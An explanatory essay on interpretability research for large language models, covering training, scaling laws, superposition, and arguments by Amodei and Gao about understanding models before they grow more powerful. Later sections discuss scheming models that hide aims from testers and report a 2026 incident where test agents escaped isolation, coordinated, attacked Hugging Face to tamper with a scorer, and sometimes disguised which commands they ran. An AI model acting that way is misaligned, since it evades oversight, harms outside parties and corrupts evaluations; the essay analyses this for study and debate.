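# Deploying AI Systems Nobody Fully Understands, and Interpretability as a Response to Scaling

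## How a large model is built, and what its builders do not know about it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters (or weights), which are numbers. Large models have billions or trillions of them. An automatic process called training adjusts these numbers until the model's predictions are good. Because no person picks the values, the engineers who build a model cannot say in detail how it summarises a contract or writes a working program.

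Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. It is now publicly debated because AI companies keep making their models more capable through scaling (adding parameters, training data and computing power) and deploy them without first understanding them. Some engineers think interpretability must catch up. Others trust testing, or doubt that anyone will ever read a large model's internals reliably.

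### Training

Engineers begin with the architecture, the fixed layout of the model's calculations. For language this is usually a variant of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. The engineers collect a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Then they set the model's parameters to random numbers, so its output is gibberish at first.

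The next step is easiest to follow in an older, smaller case. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a range of models with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a passage, a model assigns each token a probability of coming next. The training program then computes the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that spreads probability evenly over the vocabulary has a loss of about 10.8. The loss is 2.3 if the model gives the right token a probability of 0.1, and zero if it gives that token a probability of 1.

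The program then calculates, for all parameters at once, whether raising or lowering each one would have reduced the loss, and moves each slightly in that direction. Kaplan and colleagues usually repeated this 250,000 times, using 512 passages of 1,024 tokens at each step. To check that a model had learned more than its training text, they measured its loss on about 660 million tokens kept out of training.

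Engineers call this stage pretraining. The second stage is reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants, among other things. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely.

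In both stages, engineers specify what counts as success and leave the program to search for a way to achieve it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), similarly writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI methods mostly harness a "much simpler and less interpretable process" of training a predictor on a very large body of data.

### What the builders know

The builders of a large model know its training recipe. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says they set the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. He compares the work to growing a plant, where a gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis but cannot predict the exact shape that grows. Ordinary software is different because people program its features directly, such as the option to leave a tip in a food delivery app.

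The builders also know what the model does on the inputs they have tried, but these are a small fraction of the possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens, so every statement about how a model behaves in general is an inference from a sample. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a case where such an inference could go wrong. CLIP, an image model that learned to predict which text accompanied which picture on the internet, classified an apple as a phone when researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook think that ordinary reliability testing could not have foreseen this. That may be too strong, since testers would have found the error if they had thought of trying a label.

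The builders of a large model mostly do not know its mechanisms, the internal steps that lead from a given input to a given output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from AI companies, universities and nonprofits, states that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. By the review's standard, a person understands how a network reaches its decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

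Someone can know exactly how a model was built and know its behaviour very well without knowing the mechanism that produces that behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. The task is simple and anyone can check the answers, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, rather than anything like the carrying a person might do. Researchers worked this out only afterwards, by examining the network's internals.

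### Secrecy is a separate problem

AI companies also keep much of what they know from outsiders. When OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models in November 2026, Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called it "rare transparency" from a closed laboratory. Pachocki explained that OpenAI had hesitated because the figures would show competitors where it stood. Even invited examiners can publish only part of what they see. The evaluation group METR had unusually good access to Anthropic when it assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

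Disclosure would solve that problem, but it would not explain the mechanism, which the companies' own engineers don't understand either, although they can look up every parameter. The developers of open-weight models let anyone download the parameters, so a stranger can run such a model at home, record every number it computes and still not know why it gave the answer it did. Kästner and Crook define opacity as a lack of knowledge about the elements of a system that matter for a person's purposes, so how opaque a system is depends on who is asking. The company can tell a customer what data went into a model, but it doesn't have the knowledge an engineer would need to tell whether the model will behave the same way next year in a situation nobody has tried.

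### What scaling lets engineers predict

Some things about a model are predictable before it exists. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow. For models with *N* parameters (leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens), trained on ample data, they fitted this power law:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

For 1.5 billion parameters, about the largest size they trained, the formula gives a loss of 2.30, which corresponds to a typical probability of 10% for the right token. Ten times as many parameters cut the loss by about 16%, since 10^−0.076 is 0.84. That brings the loss to 1.93 and the probability to about 14%. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by 5%, and halving the loss through size alone would require roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

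These particular numbers are out of date, and they depend on the vocabulary and tokenization Kaplan and colleagues used. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats every such law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Researchers still make forecasts, though, and Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining.

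Builders can forecast a large model's loss more easily than its abilities. Loss is an average over a great many tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any one skill, so an engineer who can forecast it to two decimal places may be unable to tell which abilities will come with it. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that Pachocki matches fluent conversation to GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99, measured on OpenAI's own code, but he made that match in hindsight.

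Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often the forecast works on 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them (39%), performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, it got worse with scale, rose and then fell (or the reverse), jumped around, showed no trend, or rose steeply in a way that is hard to extrapolate, which they call breakthrough scaling. Researchers often call a skill emergent when it appears suddenly at a certain model size. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that such skills are hard to predict because performance looks the same at all the smaller scales, so an engineer who tests small models has no trend to extrapolate.

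The 39% comes from one set of tasks and one set of training runs, so other tasks or runs could give a different figure. Lourie and colleagues allow that better techniques may make such forecasts more reliable, as happened with training itself. Loss and ability are also more closely linked when the pretraining data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work in which, under that condition, the two corresponded across changes of size, architecture and even tokenisation.

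Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning at all, and much of a model's ability now comes from that stage. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examines open-weight models that reason before answering. Among models with equal perplexity (the pretraining loss on another scale), scores on a combined index of capabilities still rose about 52% as fast as they did among the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. Even a perfect forecast of a model's abilities would predict only its behaviour, without explaining the mechanism that produces it.

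### Neurons, features and circuits

A model calculates in layers, and many of the calculations take place in units that researchers call neurons. A neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a parameter, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. After training, the parameters stay fixed, while the activations change with each input. An engineer can print out every parameter and activation, but none of them is labeled with what it represents.

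A feature is a pattern of activations that stands for something a person can name, such as a place or a tone of voice. Researchers have had trouble making this precise. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions and tentatively uses the third, that a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to require that people be able to name a feature, because a model may detect something real that people have no concept for yet, such as a chemical structure that helps predict how a protein folds.

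A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out one identifiable computation. Amodei's example is a model asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates a feature for Texas, and the features for Texas and "capital" together activate one for Austin. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that tries to reverse-engineer models in this way, from their parts upwards. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023), one of the branch's founders, argues for starting with the smallest parts because a researcher who starts with a theory about the whole model will easily find misleading evidence for it.

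The work would be much easier if each neuron stood for one feature. Some do, but the vast majority in the first language models that Anthropic examined responded to a jumble of different words and concepts, according to Amodei. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things, for example surnames, cooking terms and closing brackets in computer code.

### Superposition: three features in two neurons

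The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis (still disputed for large models) that a model stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. The neurons' activations are coordinates in a space with one dimension per neuron, and a feature is a direction in that space. Features at right angles do not interfere with each other, but the space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as the model has neurons. The number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so a model has room for many more features if slight interference is acceptable.

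Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with colours. Suppose that a model has two neurons and needs to store the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, each between 0 and 1. It can give the three features directions that are 120 degrees apart:

- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue: (−1/2, −√3/2)

The model stores a colour by multiplying each feature's direction by the amount of that feature and adding the results. It reads a feature back by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching coordinate of the feature's direction and adding the products. In this arrangement, the same calculation on two different feature directions gives −1/2, so each feature's reading is its own amount minus half of each of the others. The reading for red is r − g/2 − b/2, where r, g and b are the amounts of red, green and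 blue.

If only red is active, at full strength, its output is 1 and the outputs for green and blue are each −1/2, when they should be 0. A ReLU corrects both errors by turning negative values into zero, so the network recovers all three values from two neurons. Elhage and colleagues call this negative interference "free" when only one feature is active, which explains why the networks they trained tended toward it.

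With more features active at once, the scheme gets worse and then fails:

| Active features | The two activations | Readings for red, green, blue | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| red 1 | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| red 1, green 1 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| red 1, green 0.4 | 0.8, 0.35 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| red 1, green 1, blue 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

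When two features are active at full strength, each reads as half its true amount. A weak feature next to a strong one reads as zero, though a better calculation could still recover it from the two activations. When all three features are active, no calculation can recover them, because different colours can produce the same activations. White, for example, has the same activations as black. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a less extreme case, in which a dark red (one third red, no green or blue) has the same activations as a salmon colour (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue).

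The same example shows where polysemantic neurons might come from. The second neuron's activation goes up for green and down for blue, and neither neuron responds to only one colour. A person studying the neurons one at a time would find no neuron just for green, although the model does store green.

Training can produce such an arrangement without anyone designing it. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions and varied how often the features were active. When all five were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. A threshold at zero does not remove the positive interference between neighbours in a pentagon, but a network can subtract a small amount from every reading before applying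 the threshold.

Superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that most features are absent most of the time. This seems a fair assumption for language, since few sentences concern Dallas or the colour salmon. Ivanitskiy and colleagues have worked out how many features can be on at once and still be read correctly, if each is simply on or off. For 50 features spaced as evenly as possible among 25 neurons, their theorem guarantees a correct reading for every combination of up to three. Many larger combinations can also be read correctly, including one of six that they show. As the number of neurons *d* grows, the guaranteed number rises only in proportion to the square root of *d*, while for typical random combinations the number can rise nearly as fast as *d*. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes a polysemantic network as the compressed version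 of a larger, imaginary one in which every neuron has a single meaning.

### Three tools

A sparse autoencoder is a second model meant to undo that compression. It is trained to split the first model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once, and to rebuild the original activations from them. Anthropic used this method to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei suspects that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

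A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property they chose in advance, such as deception. It finds correlations, so it can seem to find a "dog detector" in a layer that contains only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, as Olah warns.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. Anthropic did something similar when it amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models. The model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

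## The case that understanding must catch up with scale

People worried that machines would advance faster than their makers' understanding long before language models existed. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people can prevent disasters only if their understanding of their machines develops at the same pace as the machines' performance.

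Wiener had in mind programs that learned to play checkers. Such a program scored each possible move using numerical weights for factors like pieces gained and freedom to move. From time to time it stopped playing, reviewed the record of past games and changed the weights to those that best fitted the wins. Wiener reports that after 10 to 20 hours, these programs could clearly outplay their programmers. The programmers had chosen the factors, but the tactics and even the weights could surprise them.

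Wiener thought that people might, in principle, come to understand any machine they could build, but he worried that they would do so too late, because a fast machine can finish its task long before anyone works out how it did it. An off switch doesn't solve this, since an operator who cannot tell what a machine is doing does not know when to stop it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has healthy muscles but cannot stand up because he can't feel his body's position. In another of his examples, a factory owner sets his machinery to make as many bottles as possible and is bankrupted by unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

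Wiener worried mainly about speed, but by 2021 researchers were also worried about size. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observed that larger language models have more potential for unexpected and sometimes harmful behaviour. They wrote that creators and users routinely discovered previously unknown abilities in a model, even years after its training. As a remedy they proposed mechanistic interpretability, which they compared to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They hoped it would explain known safety problems, find new ones and perhaps even anticipate problems in models not yet built.

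Amodei and Olah were among the co-authors. The group began with transformers of at most two layers, when GPT-3 had 96, and left out the layers of neurons, where they had had much less success. In the two-layer models they found "induction heads", components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If "Ada Lovelace" has already appeared in a passage, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" appears.

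The late discoveries are good evidence that tests before release missed things, but weaker evidence that reverse-engineering is the remedy, since the discoveries didn't require looking inside the models.

### Amodei's argument

Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He does not set out his reasoning in numbered steps, but it comes to this:

1. Nobody designs a large model's behaviour directly. It emerges from training.
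2. Testing cannot rule out behaviour that the testers did not sample, and it is least reliable for detecting deceit.
3. Models will become more capable whether or not anyone understands them.
4. The more capable a model is, the more its errors can cost.
5. Developers therefore need to be able to see inside models, and they need to manage it before the models become extremely powerful.

Nobody designs the behaviour of models that companies train with current methods. This is an empirical fact, but it doesn't settle much by itself. Amodei calls this lack of understanding of how the models work essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, though in a footnote he lists economies, snowflakes and brain development as other systems that people understand in principle but not in detail.

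If testers draw 10,000 inputs at random from those users send, and the model handles all of them correctly, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.03% (roughly three divided by the number of trials). At a billion messages a day, that still allows up to 300,000 failures daily. More tests would lower this upper bound, so testing is informative about ordinary mistakes. It reveals much less about inputs that would almost never turn up in a random draw, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get around a model's safeguards. Amodei writes that the only way to discover a jailbreak is to find one that works.

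The other part concerns deceit. The calculation above assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but a deceptive model might not. Amodei compares testing for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists, which can be informative but is obviously unreliable.

Amodei conceded in 2025 that there was little evidence that models deceive people in this way. Experimenters who steered models' training in somewhat artificial ways had caught them lying, but nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking under realistic conditions. He attributes this partly to opacity, because researchers cannot catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts. He may be right, but this explanation makes his premise hard to test, since the evidence would also be missing if models had no such tendency. Amodei says he can sympathise with people who find the theoretical arguments unconvincing.

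The claim that capability will advance regardless is a forecast that has held so far. In their Axios column *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and that its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could qualify as artificial general intelligence. But the forecast explains only why understanding models is urgent. If companies agreed to wait until they understood their models, they would have just as much to understand and more time to do it. Amodei himself called for a slower pace in 2026.

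The claim about harm is partly factual and partly a value judgement. Amodei expects future systems to be central to the economy, technology and national security, and to act with great autonomy. Almost by definition, a mistake by such a system could do more harm than one by a chatbot. His view that it would be "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work" is a value judgement, though probably a widely shared one.

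The conclusion depends most on the claim about testing. If tests could show that a model was safe, its builders could deploy it without knowing its mechanisms, however fast AI progressed and however serious an error might be. The conclusion also assumes, without support from the premises, that people who look inside a model will find what the tests missed. Someone could accept everything Amodei says about opacity and decide instead that companies should restrict what models can do, or not deploy the most capable ones.

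Some of his other reasons for wanting interpretability don't involve deceit, though only the argument about dangerous behaviour makes it urgent. Lenders cannot use opaque models to assess mortgage applications where the law requires them to explain their decisions. Biologists get good predictions about DNA and proteins from AI but often learn little biology from them. If anyone needed to judge whether a model was conscious and doing badly, its own reports would be poor evidence, since its developers might accidentally have trained it to pretend to be fine.

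### Three per cent, and five to ten years

Interpretability still had far to go when Amodei wrote the essay. He suspected that even a small model contains a billion or more concepts, and the 30 million features Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet are at most 3% of that. The share could be much lower, because Claude 3 Sonnet was a medium-sized model and nobody has counted the concepts in any model of that kind. Researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, all by hand, while Amodei expected a single model to contain millions.

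He was still optimistic. In April 2025, he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, an "MRI for AI", within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts are right and the powerful systems arrive that early, companies will have them for three to nine years before anyone can reliably diagnose their problems.

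Anthropic aims for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which is earlier than Amodei's bet. This target may also be less demanding than the MRI, because a method could detect most of a model's problems and still miss a rare tendency to deceive. Testing is worst at finding that problem, and the argument depends most on interpretability catching it.

### A check-up before release

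Amodei wants developers to give each new model something like a brain scan. It would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and flaws that jailbreaks could exploit, and would also show what the model is good and bad at. Developers would use the scan as doctors use an MRI, diagnosing a problem, training the model further to fix it, and scanning again to check the result. Amodei thinks such scans will probably become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models. He cites an early trial in which colleagues planted a flaw in a model and several teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

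The scan would have to stay independent of training. Amodei wants interpretability to serve as a test set for a model's good behaviour, like the text engineers keep out of training to check what a model has learned. If engineers rewarded a model for looking honest on the scan, the model might learn to look honest there while remaining dishonest. He therefore says developers should be very hesitant to train production models on what interpretability tools show.

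He adds that developers should not consult the scan too many times while building a single model. Each time they change the training in response to a scan, a little information about the scan leaks into the training process, although more slowly than if they trained on it directly. Repeated rounds of diagnosis and treatment could gradually select for models whose faults don't show up on the scan. This limits the comparison with medicine, since a tumour doesn't become harder to detect on an MRI because a doctor has checked it several times. So developers could not freely repeat the cycle of scanning and treatment that Amodei describes, and he does not say how many rounds would be too many.

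### What Amodei asks for

Amodei first asks more researchers in companies, universities and nonprofits to work on interpretability, and he urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it. He thinks the subject suits academics because much of it doesn't need a huge computing budget. He especially encourages neuroscientists, who would find it far easier to collect data from an artificial network than from a brain.

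He asks governments for two things. One is a light rule requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposes mandating the scans themselves, because the technique is so immature that it isn't clear what a law should tell companies to do.

The other is to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China. If democratic countries had a lead of one or two years, he argues, they could use part of it to get interpretability ready before they built the most powerful systems. By his own dates, those systems could arrive in 2027. A two-year delay would push them to 2029, but the earliest date he forecasts for interpretability is 2030. The delay would be enough only if interpretability came sooner than he forecasts or powerful AI came later than 2027. He also doubts that companies would use the time. He writes that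 slowing down against market pressure feels like trying to stop a freight train with a toe, although he thinks truly compelling evidence of danger might just make it possible.

The essay openly states that Anthropic has a commercial interest in interpretability. The company invests in interpretability start-ups and plans to use its own research to win customers in industries that especially value explanations. Amodei urges competitors to invest too if they don't want Anthropic to have the advantage. Export controls would also hold back Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic. None of this shows that the argument is wrong, and Wiener made part of it when there was no product to sell. But readers have reason to be more careful with the parts that rest on Amodei's own judgement, such as the forecast that interpretability is on the verge of a breakthrough.

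### Who shares the concern

Evan Hubinger leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, which involves looking for ways the company's models or safeguards might fail. In one of several statements VandeHei and Allen collected in September 2026, he wrote that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard" and that auditors would need new techniques, for example ones based on interpretability, to keep up. This bears directly on Amodei's claim about testing because Hubinger's job is to test the models. But he is another source from Anthropic, and he calls for new techniques without suggesting that existing ones already meet the need.

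The other statements are broader. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, compared building a model to growing something, as Amodei does. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AI was becoming extremely capable and that no one fully understood the consequences. His remark is about AI's effects on the world, and someone could agree with it without being interested in neurons or features. VandeHei and Allen also note that every leading AI company now has a team trying to work out what its models are doing. Google DeepMind has released a large set of interpretability tools for other researchers and says it is looking for gaps between the reasoning a model writes out and its internal state.

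Two columnists chose this handful of people, so surveys give a better idea of what AI researchers in general think. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. About 15% of those they contacted replied. They asked whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning that the system would correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way people could understand.

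| Chance that users will know the true reasons in 2028 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Very unlikely (under 10%) | 26% |
| Unlikely (10–40%) | 35% |
| Even odds | 20% |
| Likely (60–90%) | 15% |
| Very likely (over 90%) | 5% |

So 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely, and 20% thought it likely or very likely. Respondents were a little more hopeful about 2043. The median respondent gave an even chance that at least some leading systems would be trustworthy in explaining their actions by then, though this condition was also easier to meet, and the date was later.

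The figures have several limits. Grace and colleagues put most of their questions to only a random part of the sample. The question was about systems that explain themselves, so a respondent who expected researchers to read models' internals by 2028 could still have answered "unlikely". Respondents also answered before Anthropic had extracted its 30 million features. Most of these researchers expected models to stay opaque, but their forecasts do not show how much that bothered them.

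A later survey suggests that this lack of understanding was not the main worry for most researchers. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, with a response rate of 7.6%. They asked what worried each person most about AI and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Only 3.8% of the answers were about black boxes, a category that included interpretability, explainability and transparency. One of these respondents wrote that "we still lack a strong theoretical framework for what happens inside an AI". Another 1.6% doubted that even experts understand AI systems, and 1.6% named the speed at which developers build ever larger models. Together, these three categories cover at most 7% of the answers, since some answers fell into more than one category. By comparison, 10.6% of the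 answers were about malicious use, 8.8% about misinformation and 7.1% about jobs.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers how they weigh a system's accuracy against an explanation of its decisions. The researchers cared less about explanations than members of the British public did in an earlier survey.

A survey question that allows only one answer can easily understate a concern that many people rank second or third. Amodei would add that many of the other worries result from opacity. He gives misuse as an example, because developers who could see what a model knows might be able to block every jailbreak systematically. But people can worry about criminals using AI without blaming opacity, and nothing in the survey suggests that most of these respondents blamed it. The case for catching up therefore has prominent supporters at the companies building the largest models, but few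 researchers in the wider field put the problem first. Both surveys predate the incident that Amodei's supporters could most easily cite.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a command line.) OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with weaker safeguards than it uses for public products, on virtual computers that it meant to isolate from one another and from the internet. None of its models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before, and some may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck found ways out of their isolation, left one another messages on an improvised message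 board and began to look for answers in other organisations' systems.

About 1,200 agents used the message board over a week and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt's (2026) summary of an outside inquiry by METR and Redwood Research. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release.

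The incident fits Amodei's claim that nobody designs a model's behaviour. OpenAI had trained some agents to work together on shared tasks, and it believes the unauthorised messages began when agents that were supposed to work alone generalised from that training. The incident also illustrates how cheating can do more harm as AI systems become more capable. They have cheated on their tasks for at least a decade. OpenAI recalls a program for a boat-racing game that went round collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course, which harmed nobody. The agents of 2026 were also cheating on a test, but they were able to take over another company's servers to do it, and OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

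The incident's implications for interpretability are less clear, because investigators learned what the agents were trying to do by reading their transcripts, without needing a probe or a sparse autoencoder. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Greenblatt reports that the agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or passwords and computing resources that the group could share. VandeHei and Allen quote the reasoning of one agent, which noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

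OpenAI could probably have found out sooner by the same means. Agents had left messages for one another during training since May, and late that month an internal team saw an agent do this and gain internet access it should not have had. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. They cleared the message board without understanding what it was for, and the tests resumed. A security alert exposed the activity on July 19. The failure seems to have been mostly in monitoring and communication, and OpenAI's response includes much more computing power for monitoring chains of thought.

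The incident therefore supports the worry about how models behave more directly than it supports the case for reading their internals. It would have done more for that case if the written reasoning had been misleading. There were some signs of this, since in more than 7% of the transcripts an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. But in the examples the investigators saw, the trick was easy to notice and the agents were only testing it. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and put most of their effort into fooling the scorer. Amodei's argument is largely about models that conceal their plans from human readers, which would be a much stronger reason to look inside.

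The investigation also showed how hard it can be to keep up with text alone. There was so much of it that METR and Redwood had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Interpretability would not obviously help with this, since a model's activations are a far larger record than its transcripts. It might help more in explaining why training produced agents with these habits, which the transcripts don't show. The Decoder reports that METR has urged companies to investigate the "motives" behind such incidents. In this case, outsiders cannot examine the internals of the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI never released it and has quarantined its weights.

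## The case for complete reverse-engineering

The scan that Amodei wants might detect dangerous tendencies without explaining everything else a model does. Some researchers want to go further and reverse-engineer models completely.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of complete reverse-engineering in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The essay gives Gao's personal opinion and appeared after Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned to more limited aims. Gao writes that fully understanding neural networks might not be possible, but that the benefits would be large enough to justify trying.

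### Why the mechanism matters

A model that behaves well in every test may have the aims its developers intended, or it may be scheming, that is, hiding different aims until it can act on them. Both hypotheses predict the same results, so more tests of the same kind will not distinguish them. But the computations behind the behaviour would differ, and someone who understood them could tell which hypothesis was true.

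Gao compares this to debugging. A programmer can add print statements to a faulty program, which display a value or two while it runs, and guess from the output what is going wrong. Each run gives only a few bits of information, and the picture the programmer builds from them can be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer pause the program and inspect its state directly, which often exposes several wrong assumptions at once.

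The comparison explains why understanding would be valuable, but it makes the task look easier than it is. A debugger is useful because it shows values next to the names a programmer gave them, and a model's activations have no such names.

Gao also argues that artificial general intelligence will probably look very different from current models, so developers need safety methods that keep working, or at least give some warning before they fail. Gao compares using a method that works for unknown reasons to fixing software by switching settings on and off until the fault goes away, without knowing which later change will bring it back.

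Engineers might make a model lie less by subtracting a steering vector. If they know which computation the vector interrupts, they can check whether the next model still uses that computation. Otherwise they can only try the vector and test for lying, and a deceptive model might pass that test. Gao thinks many of the more limited methods "will definitely break at some point" and that their users are hoping they last long enough. But knowledge of mechanisms can also go out of date, since a circuit in one model may not exist in a model with a different architecture.

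Other supporters go further than Gao. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports their view that only full understanding can rule out hidden failures. Partial understanding can reveal a deceptive mechanism in a model, but it cannot show that the model has none, because the mechanism could be in the part nobody has explained. This is a good reason to want completeness, but it sets a very high bar, because even a small unexplained part could contain the problem.

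### Measuring understanding

Nobody has a precise definition of "full understanding". Gao doesn't think this matters much yet, because companies have made rapid progress towards artificial general intelligence without a precise definition of that either. Gao proposes two ways to measure progress towards full understanding.

One method tests explanations of features. A researcher describes when a feature is active, for example "inside a double-quoted string". Someone (or another model) uses only that description to predict the feature's activation on each token of a text, and the researcher runs the model with the predicted activations in place of the real ones. If the model performs as well as before, the explanation has captured everything about the feature that mattered to the model's performance. If the feature also grows stronger towards the end of a string, and the model uses this, the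 model will perform worse because the description leaves this out.

The other measure tests whether a circuit is faithful, meaning that it actually produces the behaviour. The circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers remove everything else, and necessary if the behaviour disappears when they remove only the circuit.

The result depends on what "remove" means. A common choice is mean ablation, which freezes each removed part at its average activation. Causal scrubbing is stricter and makes two demands:

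- Researchers must be able to give any part outside the circuit any value that it takes on ordinary text, not just its average, without harming performance.
- They must be able to swap any two activations that their explanation treats as meaning the same thing. If they say that a neuron only signals "this is a string", replacing its activation of 2.1 on one string with 3.4 from another should change nothing.

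Gao admits that the strictest measures anyone can think of give every existing method "a score of precisely zero". Researchers therefore use weaker measures and tighten them as their methods improve. But a circuit that passes a harder test looks no more impressive than an earlier one that passed an easier test, so few people want to write a paper about it. Gao responds that the field should value rigour more. The zeros are hard to interpret because they could reflect either a young field or an impossible goal.

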